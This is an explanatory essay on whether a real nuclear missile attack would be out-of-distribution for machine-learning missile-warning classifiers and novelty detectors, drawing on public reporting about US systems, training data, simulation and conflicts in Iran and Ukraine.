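# Why a real nuclear attack would be out-of-distribution for any warning classifier

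## Missile warning, trained classifiers and novelty detectors

Missile warning means detecting a missile launch, working out the missile's type and where it will land, and telling whoever must decide how to respond. The United States has kept infrared satellites in orbit for this since 1970. Its military now wants machine learning to do more of the sorting, because the sensors produce far more signals than crews can comfortably check. A machine-learning model learns from examples, but no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so there are no recordings of the attack that the warning network exists to detect. Engineers who expect a model to meet things unlike its examples often add a novelty detector, a second program that flags when the model's answer shouldn't be trusted. Because a real attack would be unlike the model's examples, the detector seems likely to mark the model's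 answer as unreliable when the crew most needs it.

Whether that is right depends a good deal on where the model sits in the warning chain, so it helps to follow one missile through it.

### One launch, from satellite to President

When an intercontinental ballistic missile launches, its engines burn for a few minutes, and satellites detect the intense infrared light from the exhaust. The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) does most of this detection, with satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which keep pace with the Earth's rotation, and further sensors in long elliptical orbits. The satellites can scan large areas and also concentrate on a smaller one, according to *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS. The older Defense Support Program operated alongside SBIRS until September 2026, when the Space Force retired its last two satellites,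 Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*.

The data go down to a control station at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado. *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), the Space Operations Command directive that sets out each warning unit's duties, requires the 2nd Space Warning Squadron there to analyse, characterise and validate the data before passing them on. Heat alone is weak evidence of a missile, because the same sensors pick up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. The ground software therefore links bright points from successive images into a track, a record of one object's movement over time, and the crew then has to establish whether the track is a missile. A trained model could help pick faint hot spots out of a cluttered background or sort finished tracks into real and false.

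If the object is a missile, analysts can identify its type by matching its track against known profiles, since rockets differ in how long they burn, how fast they climb and when they drop their stages. The type narrows down how far the missile can fly and what it probably carries. A trained classifier suits this task well because the list of possible types is fixed.

Once the engines stop, the missile coasts, and gravity determines most of the rest of its path. Software can compute where and when it will land from its position and velocity at burnout. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes systems that calculate each incoming weapon's trajectory, predicted point of impact and time left, and that compare the tracks with intelligence databases to judge whether an alert is genuine.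 The trajectory calculation is mostly physics, which leaves less for a learned model to do, though it might refine the estimate.

Some minutes later the missile, or by then its warhead and anything else it has released, rises above the horizon of a ground radar. The directive lists seven such radars, including sites in Massachusetts, California and Greenland. Radar detects reflected radio waves, not heat, so a fire that produces a false infrared track produces no matching radar track. Space Operations Command, which ran the warning units, says both are wanted because satellite outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". Saltini and colleagues write that a US alert goes out only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. They worked from open sources and filled some gaps by inference, so the rule may be less clear-cut in practice.

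Models could also help tell warheads from debris and decoys. Combat Forces Command, the Space Force's operational command, has accepted a new radar in Alaska for missile warning. The radar is designed to separate lethal from non-lethal objects, an ability the command credits to "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms". Those algorithms may or may not include trained models.

All of this goes to a round-the-clock operations centre in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, staffed by US and Canadian personnel (Missile Warning Center, 2022), and to the command centre of NORAD, the joint US–Canadian aerospace defence command. *Defensive Watch*, an old Air & Space Forces Magazine article, describes the job as detecting threats, assessing them, and giving the assessment to the people who must decide on a response. The crews have to judge whether the launches are an attack and, if so, how large it is,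 who launched it and what it will hit. This attack assessment goes to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Canadian Prime Minister, among others.

A trained model could also be used at this last step. It would consider all the launches together, including their number, timing, launch areas and predicted targets, and output a label such as "attack" or "test". That would be very different from a model that filters single tracks, but much of the public discussion of AI in missile warning doesn't make clear which one the speaker means.

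### What the public record shows

The best-documented use of machine learning is near the bottom of the chain. According to Sodders (2023), *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an official press article, Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. If both figures describe the same stream, about five events a month are real. To reduce the false alarms, the Space Force funded a filter called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. It analyses dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and sorts tracks into real and false as they arrive. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut the false ones by 80% and discarded no real events.

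That is a good result, though an 80% cut would still leave about 240 false alarms for each real event. Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the trial. At a ratio of 1 to 1,200, there would have been only about 83, and a filter that lost none of 83 could still have a true loss rate of up to 3.5% (at the usual 95% confidence level). The trial may well have included more real tracks.

John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, which developed the software, told C4ISRNET that the filter learns from real-world data and that doubtful tracks still go to the operator, who makes the decision. This seems slightly inconsistent with the promise that operators will have fewer tracks to look at. Presumably the filter keeps many tracks but lowers their priority. The Space Force planned to accept the software by early 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile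 Tracks By 80%* reported that it would go into use in the SBIRS ground stations that year. Neither the company nor the Space Force appears to have announced since then whether it did.

The filter is a warning classifier, a trained model that sorts sensor data or tracks into categories. The categories might be missile types, or they might be space launch, false signal and attack. This filter has two categories, real and false, and no category for attack.

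The larger programme is FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), a new ground system for SBIRS and the satellites due to follow it. Sodders, in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, writes that FORGE is meant to take in data from old and new satellites and other sensors, fuse them, process them fast and get them to the forces that need them. The 11th Space Warning Squadron, also at Buckley, accepted the second FORGE delivery on 23 September 2025. Three weeks later SciTec (2025), the contractor for the processing software, announced that the delivery brings "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that the system can now detect more and stealthier threats sooner and track them longer. In a later release about adding data from another satellite, SciTec again credited AI and machine learning with processing the incoming streams. Defense Daily's *Firefly Aerospace Says Space Systems Command Using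 FORGE for WFOV Satellite* covered that milestone and attributed the news to the company.

The official announcements confirm the acceptance, the date, the contractor and the software's purpose. Space Operations Command promises more accuracy "at a faster cadence". Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's systems, describes improved sensor processing, extended tracking and faster threat detection. Neither announcement contains the terms "AI" or "machine learning", which is slightly surprising because Space Systems Command readily promotes AI elsewhere. But "AI/ML" is a broad term, and SciTec's claim could be true even if the software only uses fairly ordinary pattern recognition in its image processing. The claim comes from a vendor's press release, and no official source specifies which parts of the stack it covers.

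The delivery does not by itself prove that the President's warning now passes through SciTec's code. The 11th squadron accepted the software, and Space Operations Command calls the squadron its first unit to use FORGE. Under the 2022 directive, the 11th develops new applications and tests experimental solutions, while the 2nd squadron runs the main control station and feeds the strategic warning network. The directive still listed FORGE as a future addition for the 2nd squadron, though the division of labour may have changed since then.

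Less is documented about missile typing. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge*, an article on the command's AI plans, mentions a tool to help a warning crew immediately identify the type of missile it is tracking, but only in a list of what examples "could include". The Pentagon also seems to consider the problem unsolved. Military Times reported that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit was asking companies for AI software to identify space and missile threats. The unit said existing tools have trouble separating closely spaced objects, tracking emerging threats and keeping their threat models current. It wants "confidence-scored alerts" that could go to an analyst or directly into an automated workflow.

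None of these documents describes a deployed classifier that declares a nuclear attack, but much of the nuclear command system is secret, so this is weak evidence that none exists. Saltini and colleagues think it very likely that AI is already entering nuclear command systems, and they expect it to combine sensor data to reduce false alarms, but they infer this from official hints. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which has little to do with warning. They also report that General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded US nuclear forces, called AI "central" to modernising the system and insisted that humans would keep the final say over nuclear use. The Space Force has paid for a classifier that labels single tracks, but for now one that labels whole attacks can only be treated as a hypothetical design.

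### When an input is unlike the training data

A supermarket self-checkout camera illustrates the problem. Suppose its maker trained it on pictures of apples, pears, oranges and bananas. The range of fruit in those pictures, and how often each kind appears, is the training distribution. A customer then puts a dragon fruit on the scale. The new picture is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from a different source than the training pictures. The classifier has no label for dragon fruit and no option to reject the picture. Many classifiers spread a total of 100% over their labels whatever the input, so the screen may well show "apple, 90%". That figure means only that apple fits better than pear, orange or banana, which can be true even when none of the labels fits.

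A novelty detector checks that by computing a score for how much the new picture differs from the training pictures. If the score passes a threshold that the engineers set beforehand, the detector flags the picture, meaning that nobody should rely on the classifier's output for it. The maker decides separately what happens next. Under a rule of abstention, the checkout withholds the classification and calls an assistant. The maker could instead have the checkout show "apple" with a warning, or just log the flag for review the following week.

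The novelty detector's threshold is a compromise, because a low one calls an assistant for every bruised apple until the assistants stop responding, while a high one lets the dragon fruit through as an apple.

Novelty also depends on which features the detector compares. A dragon fruit weighs a few hundred grams, like many other purchases, so a detector that used only weight would not flag it, but its colour and shape resemble nothing in the training pictures. Calling a fruit or a missile "out-of-distribution" is therefore incomplete without specifying which features are being compared.

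There is a clear case for putting such a detector next to a warning classifier, because the inputs in missile warning change over time. Engineers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, so a figure such as 99% holds for new inputs only while they keep coming from that source. Stengel said of his own product that when a country modifies a weapon or introduces a new one, Northrop Grumman has to add it to the training scenarios. From the new missile's first flight until the retraining, the classifier keeps assigning the old labels.

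The sensors also change. One family of satellites went out of service in September 2026, and FORGE has started taking in data from a new wide-field sensor. A classifier trained on data from one set of sensors can end up receiving data from another, even if no foreign army has done anything. Sodders adds that the Space Force expects new satellites, geopolitical shifts and real-world events to increase the number of tracks, both real and false.

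A crew cannot tell from the classifier's output whether an input is unfamiliar, because the verdict comes in the same format either way, and often with the same confidence. Good test results only show how the model performed in the past. A novelty detector gives the crew a running check on whether the model is fit to judge the current input. None of the public accounts of the US system mentions one, but a careful reviewer would ask for this sort of safeguard.

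### The argument

Engineers could place a novelty detector alongside a warning classifier and have the system abstain whenever the detector flags an input. The classifier's training data would be limited to missile tests, space launches, conventional missile strikes, exercises and simulations. Arguably, this safeguard would fail during a real nuclear attack, when it is needed most.

1. The training data contain no real nuclear attack, because no one has ever launched one with missiles.
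2. A real nuclear attack would differ from everything that the training data do contain.
3. A working novelty detector flags inputs that differ from the training data.
4. So a working novelty detector would flag a real nuclear attack, and the system would withhold the classifier's verdict on it.

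## What warning classifiers can be trained on

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons policy, argued against using AI anywhere in the US nuclear command system at a January 2025 CSIS debate covered by Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*. He asked what training data set exists for nuclear war and answered, "Thankfully, we don't have one." He argued that a model might do well in peacetime, leading crews to trust it, and then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its data. Some self-driving cars have driven into parked fire engines, even though they have plenty of real driving to learn from.

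Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official and congressional staffer, took the other side. She said the military should "absolutely" use software if it can recognise patterns, classify objects and determine flight paths any faster. An intercontinental missile needs at most half an hour to reach its target, so the longer crews take to work out what is happening, the less time the President has to decide. Neither speaker wanted AI to decide whether to launch.

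Mineiro and Scharre were partly discussing different jobs. Mineiro's examples mostly involve software dealing with one missile at a time, and sensors have recorded a great many missiles, whereas Scharre was asking about a whole war. Falcone, a naval officer, held both views in his master's thesis, *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture* (2019). He thought that picking false positives out of sensor data was one of the more natural near-term uses of machine learning, but he also listed data among the three main weaknesses of such systems.

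The first step of the argument, that the training data contain no real nuclear attack, is true, but we can infer little from it about what the data do contain.

### Tests, space launches and fires

Flight tests provide the best recordings of the missiles that matter most. A test missile carries no live warhead, but its engines should look much the same to a satellite as those of an armed one. The United States knows exactly what it launched and when, so it can easily label recordings of its own tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that two demonstration satellites tracked an unarmed Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental missile, on a flight from California and sent the data to a missile defence centre in Colorado for analysis.

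These tests are rare, though. The United States flies only a few Minuteman IIIs in most years, usually one at a time. For foreign missiles, analysts have to wait until another country runs a test, then use other intelligence to identify what flew. In *Fiscal Year 2027 Priorities and Posture of United States Space Command*, presented to a Senate committee in March 2026, General Stephen Whiting, the head of the command, mentioned North Korean tests of an intermediate-range missile with a hypersonic glide vehicle, a warhead carrier that can manoeuvre on its way down (Whiting, 2026). He also mentioned the DF-61, an intercontinental missile that China unveiled in September 2025. Parading a missile on a truck produces no flight data, so a classifier may have few recorded flights of a new type, or none.

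Space launches are much more common, at several a week worldwide, and operators usually announce them. A classifier can learn from them what a large rocket looks like when it isn't a threat. Space rockets and missiles are closely related. Whiting said that Iran's work on space rockets directly helps it develop longer-range missiles.

A new sensor starts with no recordings. The Space Development Agency is building a large network of small satellites in low orbit. In April 2024, its first tracking satellites were collecting and transmitting data, but none had yet been in the right place during a missile launch, according to Albon (2024) in *Space Development Agency satellites poised to track first missile test*. Engineers could start with recordings from older satellites, but those satellites orbit much higher and use different detectors, so the same missile would look different.

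Most of what the satellites record has nothing to do with missiles. SBIRS images the whole Earth every ten seconds and picks up explosions, fires and plane crashes. CSIS reports 8,000 infrared events for 2014 and more than 7,000 for the first eight months of 2015. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) reports a general's estimate of "tens of thousands" over two years. It's unclear what either source counts as an event, or whether missiles are included, so I wouldn't read a trend into these numbers.

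The National Air and Space Intelligence Center, the Air Force's unit for analysing foreign weapons, keeps a catalogue of the infrared and other signatures of missiles, aircraft and military hardware. CSIS describes it as an aid to understanding crowded battlefields. The catalogue would also make a good set of labelled examples for training a classifier, though no public source confirms that anyone has used it that way.

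Exercises are another possible source of training data, and planners can put any attack into them. The BBC's *'Sparring in space'* describes a July 2025 drill in the Buckley operations room, in which the crew called out "Launch Yemen" and then "Launch Iran". Some exercises use injects, simulated sensor or message data that staff feed into the warning system. An inject can represent a full nuclear attack, which no recording does. But staff write injects to train people, and many probably consist of messages or finished tracks, which would be no use to a model that works on raw images. Engineers would also need to keep injects separate from live data, because crews have mistaken an exercise for an attack before.

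### How a simulator makes a labelled example

When sensors don't supply enough examples, researchers can generate more. *Generating synthetic IR imagery to train modern deep learning detection and recognition* (Perez, Vanstone and colleagues, 2023), a joint project of the US Army and Lockheed Martin, gives the usual reason for doing so, which is that there isn't enough infrared training data, especially for military uses.

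One simulator built for this kind of sensor is ASSET, the Sensor and Scene Emulation Tool of the Air Force Institute of Technology. AFIT makes it available to US government agencies and their contractors. Young, Steward and Gross (2017), in *Development and validation of the AFIT scene and sensor emulator for testing*, explain that developers need to know exactly what is in each image, and that this is impractical with real sensors. Fernandez (2019), in *A Focal Plane Array and Electronics Model for CMOS and CCD Sensors*, describes how the program makes one image:

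1. The user supplies a picture of the background and a settings file that describes the sensor, the viewing angle, the sun and the atmosphere.
2. The program calculates the light and heat coming from each point of the scene. It adds reflected sunlight to the heat that the ground gives off, reduces the total by what the air absorbs, and adds the air's own contribution.
3. It passes the result through a model of the telescope. The optics blur each point, block some of the radiation and add a faint glow of their own.
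4. It works out how many photons reach each pixel during one exposure, and how many electrons they release in the detector. It then adds the stray electrons and random noise that a real detector produces.
5. It converts the electrons into a whole number for each pixel. The grid of numbers is the finished image.

In the basic version of the model, the last two steps come down to one formula:

counts = (photons × efficiency + stray electrons + noise) ÷ electrons per count, rounded down

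Suppose 50,000 photons reach a pixel and the detector converts 60% of them into 30,000 electrons. Stray electrons and noise add 507, for a total of 30,507. If each count stands for 10 electrons, the result is 3,050.7 counts, which the program rounds down to 3,050.

Fernandez replaced this basic version with a more detailed model of the electronics and compared it with a real high-speed camera. In one test with no light, the camera's pixels averaged 547.1 counts and the simulated ones 547.6. This is good evidence that ASSET gets detector noise about right. The camera never recorded missile exhaust, so the comparison doesn't show whether ASSET simulates exhaust accurately.

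The image still needs a target and a label. In *Point-Source Target Detection and Localization in Single-Frame Infrared Imagery* (2023), Stumpp, Byrne and George used ASSET to simulate a sensor in geostationary orbit and put one small target at a random place in each image. From that distance a missile is a point, but the optics spread its light over several pixels, and the simulator's output gives the share that lands on each. The researchers labelled a pixel "target" if it received more than 2.5% of the light or physically contained the target, and "background" otherwise, so nobody had to draw labels by hand. By comparison, a standard public data set of real infrared images had 427 images, labelled by hand with some errors.

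Simulation can also produce training images in large numbers. Stumpp and colleagues generated 700,000 images and kept 420,000 after removing those with missing output or a target outside the frame. They then picked 161,000 with fainter targets as a benchmark. The networks they trained consistently found more than 80% of the targets with few false alarms, but both the training and test images came from the simulator, so the result doesn't measure how well the networks would do on real images.

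There are signs that the people who build warning systems are interested. Fernandez's sponsors included the intelligence center's Ballistic Missile Analysis Squadron. An award summary on Inknowvation describes a proposal by AFIT and a company called Toyon to use ASSET data to develop deep-learning software for the Space Development Agency's satellites. Because this is only a proposal, it is weak evidence about what software the satellites now run.

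A nuclear attack is hard to simulate mostly because of the scenario. An engineer could add 300 missiles to a simulated scene without making the physics of each bright point less accurate. But someone would still have to choose where the missiles start, how far apart they launch and what their targets are. Those choices would come from a guess about an enemy's war plan, and the engineer couldn't use ASSET's equations to check that guess.

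### The attacks that sensors have recorded

A warning classifier could be trained on detections of missiles fired in combat. The old Defense Support Program satellites detected Iraqi missiles during the 1991 Gulf War, according to Albon's report on their retirement. In January 2020, SBIRS detected more than a dozen missiles that Iran fired at US forces in Iraq. Until then, launches had mostly come one at a time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*, and since then crews have seen more and more of them at once.

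On 13 April 2024 Iran attacked Israel with about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones. The commander of the warning crews called the volume "unprecedented". On 1 October Iran fired about 200 more missiles, almost all of them ballistic, from multiple locations. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a Space Force article, gives similar figures of more than 150 missiles in April and nearly 200 in October. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* reports that both SBIRS and the older satellites gave warning of these attacks, so there should be recordings from two kinds of sensor.

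The attacks have since become larger. Whiting told the Senate that Iran launched over 500 ballistic missiles "in mass salvos" during its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. Another war began on 28 February 2026, when the US and Israel struck Iran and Iran responded with missile attacks. In April, Whiting said US sensors were detecting the launches and passing on the information in real time, but *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026) reports no total from him. Iran also deliberately attacked US radars, according to Defense One's *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’* (2026).

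Ukraine has probably added more launches than any of these. In April 2023 General James Dickinson, then head of US Space Command, said the United States had tracked more than 11,000 missile launches since Russia's invasion in February 2022. Everstine, in *Spacecom*, also quotes him describing these as warnings of "theater launches", meaning launches within a region. Whiting gives the newest official figure, over 6,000 launches worldwide in 2025. Brown (2026), in *How UK space command is helping the US detect Iranian missiles*, reports that one British squadron, at the Fylingdales radar in Yorkshire, had tracked about 4,000 a year since the invasion and far more since the latest Iran war began.

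These numbers don't fit together well. Dickinson's count works out to roughly 9,500 launches a year from one war, well above Whiting's total for the world in 2025. The firing may have slowed down, or Dickinson may have included smaller rockets that Whiting left out. Whiting's total also comes to about 500 real launches a month, while Sodders's two figures for the false-track filter imply about five. Sodders's figures therefore probably described two different streams of data.

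Most of these launches were of short- or medium-range missiles, but a few involved missiles closer to those that would be used in a nuclear attack. In November 2024 Russia fired its Oreshnik at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile that can carry multiple warheads, including nuclear ones, and the Pentagon said its design was based on an intercontinental missile. In March 2026 Iran fired two intermediate-range missiles towards Diego Garcia, a British–American base in the Indian Ocean. Brown writes that the US satellite and radar network would have picked them up.

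### Recorded is not the same as used for training

The public evidence of how these recordings were used is mostly about training crews. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* reports that crews used the data to build new training scenarios after the April 2024 attack. Squadrons ran their crews through simulations of large attacks, and the Space Force rushed out software updates that improved how the data was displayed. The crews were faster in October, and Ayre credits one team with cutting its processing time by more than 38%. General Douglas Schiess, who commanded the Space Force's operational units, attributed the improvement to better tactics and less delay in the system, according to U.S. Space Force's *Space Force and Air Force Leaders Discuss Missile Defense Strategy*. None of these accounts mentions retraining a model.

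Still, it would be odd if nobody had done so, because the recordings exist and the military has good reason to want a classifier that can cope with the next salvo. The false-track filter, at least, learns from real-world data, though Stengel didn't say which. Stumpp and colleagues complain only that real missile-warning data aren't public, so it's unclear how much the military holds in secret. But the intelligence center helped pay for ASSET even though it keeps a signature catalogue. That suggests that even an organisation with access to secret recordings finds them insufficient for some purposes, perhaps because they lack exact labels.

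The number of training examples in the recordings depends on what the classifier has to label. The April 2024 attack provides about 120 examples of ballistic missiles for a classifier that labels single tracks, but only one example for a classifier that labels whole attacks. Six thousand launches in a year is a lot of data for the track classifier, but it might contain only a few dozen useful salvos for the attack classifier, most of them from the same two or three countries.

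A filter that separates real missiles from false tracks therefore has plenty of real missiles to train on, and it hardly matters whether any of them carried a nuclear warhead. A classifier that identifies missile types has less data, since it depends on occasional tests for the longest-range ones. Even a classifier that labels whole attacks could train on real hostile fire, including salvos of well over a hundred ballistic missiles. But it would have no recordings of a nuclear attack, and most importantly none of a large raid by intercontinental missiles. For these it would have only exercises and simulations, which reflect how their designers imagined an attack.

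## How a nuclear attack would differ from the training data

The second step of the argument is that a real nuclear attack would differ from everything in the training data. The missiles might be of an unfamiliar kind, or far more of them might be in the air at once than anyone has recorded. The attacker might have damaged the sensors beforehand, or might strike when nobody expects it. These differences would not all affect every classifier. A filter that sorts single tracks has no information about how many other missiles are flying or about the political situation, while a classifier that labels whole attacks might have both.

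### One missile

A missile's brightness, acceleration and burn time depend on its engines and stages, not on its warhead. An armed Minuteman III should therefore burn for about three minutes and reach roughly seven kilometres a second, as it does in tests.

Crews can't tell from the track alone whether a missile is nuclear. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 article by a naval officer and a nuclear scientist, notes that the US military has wanted conventional missiles that can strike anywhere in the world at short notice. US satellite sensors can detect the flash and radiation of a nuclear explosion, but they can only confirm an attack after a weapon has gone off.

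The trajectory is more likely to be new. Countries test long-range missiles from a few launch sites towards a few impact areas. The United States usually fires from California towards the Marshall Islands, and Russia often fires from its north-west towards the Kamchatka peninsula. In a Russian attack on the United States, the missiles would come from operational silos and submarines, and many would cross the Arctic. The different trajectories would matter little to a classifier that uses only brightness, acceleration and burn time, but one that also uses the launch point and heading would receive values that no test has produced.

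North Korea's tests are an extreme case because the country fires its longest-range missiles almost straight up so that they come down nearby. In November 2017 its Hwasong-15 climbed to nearly 4,500 kilometres and landed about 950 kilometres away, in the sea near Japan. If fired at an American city, the same missile would produce exhaust that matched the recordings, but it would stay much lower and fly about ten times as far.

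Engineers can fill this gap fairly well by simulation. They can use the recorded brightness of a known missile to calculate how it would look on any other path, since the laws of motion are the same in a test and a war. They can't do this with much confidence for a type that has never flown. But a real attack with well-tested missiles would add little that is new, and a classifier that labels single tracks might well label them correctly.

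### Many missiles at once

If 300 missiles of a familiar type took off together, each would still have its usual brightness, speed and burn time. A classifier that processes one track at a time could label all 300 correctly, and a novelty detector that compares single tracks might flag none of them.

The same launches would look very different to a classifier that labels whole raids. The Iranian salvo of October 2024 had about 200 missiles, all from one country and aimed at targets within about 2,000 kilometres. A large Russian attack might include a few hundred intercontinental missiles from silo fields spread across thousands of kilometres, and others from submarines, all launched within minutes. The number alone wouldn't be so far beyond what satellites have recorded, but nobody has recorded that many long-range missiles heading for another continent at the same time, from that many places.

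People can also recognise this sort of novelty. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American privates were practising with a radar in Hawaii when they detected more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away. One of them, Joseph Lockard, later called this "the largest group I had ever seen on the oscilloscope". He checked the equipment, found no fault and reported the sighting. *Bolt Out of the Blue* recounts that headquarters told him these were friendly bombers. The aircraft were part of the Japanese force of 353 that attacked Pearl Harbor soon afterwards.

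A large raid can also make individual missiles harder to track. Missiles launched close together may blur into one bright spot, and software may join the start of one missile's track to the end of another's. The Pentagon's request for new software lists closely spaced objects as a known weakness.

Something similar happened to human operators in the 2026 war with Iran. In an opinion piece, *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, Laird writes that Kuwaiti crews with a cluttered radar picture mistook three American F-15E fighters for Iranian threats during a dense barrage and shot them down. The airmen survived. The case involved aircraft and people rather than missiles and a classifier, but the F-15E is a familiar aircraft, so the crowded sky probably contributed to the mistake.

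Exercises and simulations can include raids of any size, but only as their designers imagine them. A real raid could closely resemble one of those guesses or differ greatly from all of them.

### Sensors under attack

The recordings mostly come from sensors that were working normally. In a nuclear war an attacker would have good reason to disable the sensors first, and Iran did something like this with conventional weapons in 2026.

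Iran first concentrated on hangars and systems that detect incoming strikes, then on warehouses and housing, according to an Associated Press analysis in The Times of Israel's *Iran strikes on US Mideast bases first took out early-warning systems*. The analysis used satellite images and interviews with four regional officials. By the end of August, more than 115 strikes had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 sites with US equipment.

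The best-documented loss is an AN/TPY-2, a transportable radar that tracks missiles for the American THAAD defence system, at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. A US official confirmed its destruction, according to a Bloomberg report repeated in ARY News' *Iran destroys $300M US missile defence radar in Jordan*. *Iran has hit far more U.S. military assets than reported* (2026), a Washington Post study of satellite images republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, also found damage to THAAD radars and equipment at the base and at two sites in the United Arab Emirates.

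Iran also hit a much larger radar in Qatar, an AN/FPS-132. Qatar owns it, but it belongs to the same family as the American early-warning radars in California and Greenland. TRT World reports that the Qatari authorities confirmed the damage. Photographs show burnt wiring and components, but The Aviationist (2026) cautions that outsiders cannot tell from them whether the radar still works. Even partial damage could reduce coverage and tracking quality, though other sensors in the region would limit the loss.

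The reports conflict about some other sites. For example, the Associated Press counts enclosures in Bahrain as radar equipment, while The Space Review identifies the wrecked structures there as satellite communications terminals. The strikes' effect on strategic warning is also unclear, since Iran attacked regional radars but not the ones that guard North America.

The strikes show how damage to sensors could mislead a classifier. In peacetime, a hot spot with no matching track from a radar in range is probably a false alarm. Once the radar is destroyed, a real missile also produces a hot spot with no matching track. A classifier trained on peacetime data, without information about which sensors are working, could dismiss that missile as a false alarm.

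The satellites also have weak points on the ground. Lieutenant General Rick Zellmann, Whiting's deputy, pointed out that even a network of 10,000 satellites relies on a few ground stations, which cheap attack drones could destroy. Defense Daily's *SPACECOM Officials See Use For, And Threat From, Space Fires* quotes him saying that the danger to fixed sites was already evident in the Middle East.

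### What a nuclear explosion does to radar and infrared

Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could disrupt sensors that haven't been attacked directly. Most of what is publicly known about these effects comes from a few tests. In 1958 the United States exploded two 3.8-megaton weapons, code-named Teak and Orange, about 77 and 43 kilometres above the Pacific. Teak disrupted long-distance radio over a large area for hours. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon, Starfish Prime, at 400 kilometres. That test put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and left a belt of fast electrons around the Earth that damaged several satellites.

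The standard reference, *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* by Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan (1977), explains how a nuclear explosion disrupts radar. Radiation from the explosion knocks electrons off air molecules. When a radar wave passes through this air, it shakes the free electrons, which then collide with molecules and turn some of the wave's energy into heat. The wave weakens in both directions, so the echo may be too faint to detect. The free electrons also bend the wave, which can make the radar show an object in the wrong place. Radioactive debris keeps freeing electrons long after the flash.

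Low-frequency radars suffer most. Outside the fireball, the loss is roughly proportional to one over the square of the frequency:

loss in decibels ∝ 1 ÷ frequency²

Large early-warning radars work at around 430 megahertz and the AN/TPY-2 at around 10,000 megahertz, about 23 times higher. The loss in decibels is therefore about 540 times smaller at the higher frequency. If a patch of disturbed air weakens the early-warning radar's signal by 20 decibels, only 1% of the signal is left. The same patch would weaken the AN/TPY-2's signal by about 0.04 decibels, a loss of less than 1%. The fireball can block both radars while it is hot enough.

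Infrared satellites detect missiles as small bright points, but a high-altitude explosion heats a huge volume of air until it glows. The glow can hide the exhaust of a missile behind it or overload part of the detector. Fast electrons that hit the detector also create bright spots where there is no heat source. Less is public about these effects than about the ones on radar.

The explosion also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can damage electronics. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Electronic Warfare* (2012), a US military manual, warns that a high-altitude explosion can cause serious disruption across a continent-sized area. This disruption could affect the communication links and computers the classifier depends on, as well as the sensors.

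Nobody has set off a nuclear weapon at high altitude since 1962, and the United States only began keeping infrared warning satellites in orbit in 1970. So there are no recordings of today's satellites responding to such an explosion, and engineers have to rely on simulations built on old measurements and physics.

Satellites detect a launch long before the missile arrives, so they would detect the first wave through undisturbed air unless the attacker began with a high-altitude explosion. The attacker could do that with a weapon already in orbit. In March 2026, Whiting told senators that a Russian nuclear weapon in orbit was potentially "the single greatest threat to our space architecture", according to the U.S. Department of War's *Leaders Say Nuclear Forces, Space Domain Paramount to National Security* (2026).

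### The political setting

Crews interpret launches partly by what else is happening. A single missile from a known test site during a quiet week is probably a test, but the same launch during a war would cause far more alarm. A classifier for whole attacks might therefore use alert levels, troop movements or intelligence reports as well as sensor data.

The recordings cover many conventional wars and international crises, but none that ended in a nuclear missile attack. Exercises do simulate such attacks, but they follow a fairly standard script. *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes a pattern in which political tension rises, forces go on higher alert, extra staff arrive, and the nuclear exchange comes at the end. The paper raises the concern that crews who train this way will doubt a surprise attack.

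A classifier could learn the same habit. If every simulated attack follows a crisis, the model may treat a crisis as a feature of an attack and underestimate the chance that a launch without one is an attack. It might also be more likely to mistake a harmless space launch for an attack when tensions are high. Engineers could vary the political conditions in the simulations to prevent this, but they would have to guess how often an attack should come as a surprise.

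The table compares the four levels.

| Level | What sensors have recorded | What exists only in simulation | What neither covers reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single missile | Tests, space launches and conventional strikes | Known missiles on wartime trajectories | Types that have never flown, and behaviour kept secret until war |
| Raid | Salvos of about 200 ballistic missiles, mostly of short or medium range | Hundreds of intercontinental missiles from many areas at once | The attacker's real plan |
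| Condition of the sensors | The loss of regional radars, and the effects of the 1958 and 1962 tests on older equipment | Today's sensors during high-altitude nuclear explosions | The actual mix of physical damage, jamming and nuclear effects |
| Political and military context | Conventional wars, and crises that ended without nuclear use | Nuclear war after a scripted crisis | The events and deception before a real nuclear attack |

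### What the attacker can choose

A country planning a nuclear attack can consider what the defender has seen before and try to fool its warning classifier. The attacker knows a good deal about the defender's data, because much of the data on the attacker's missiles comes from its own tests.

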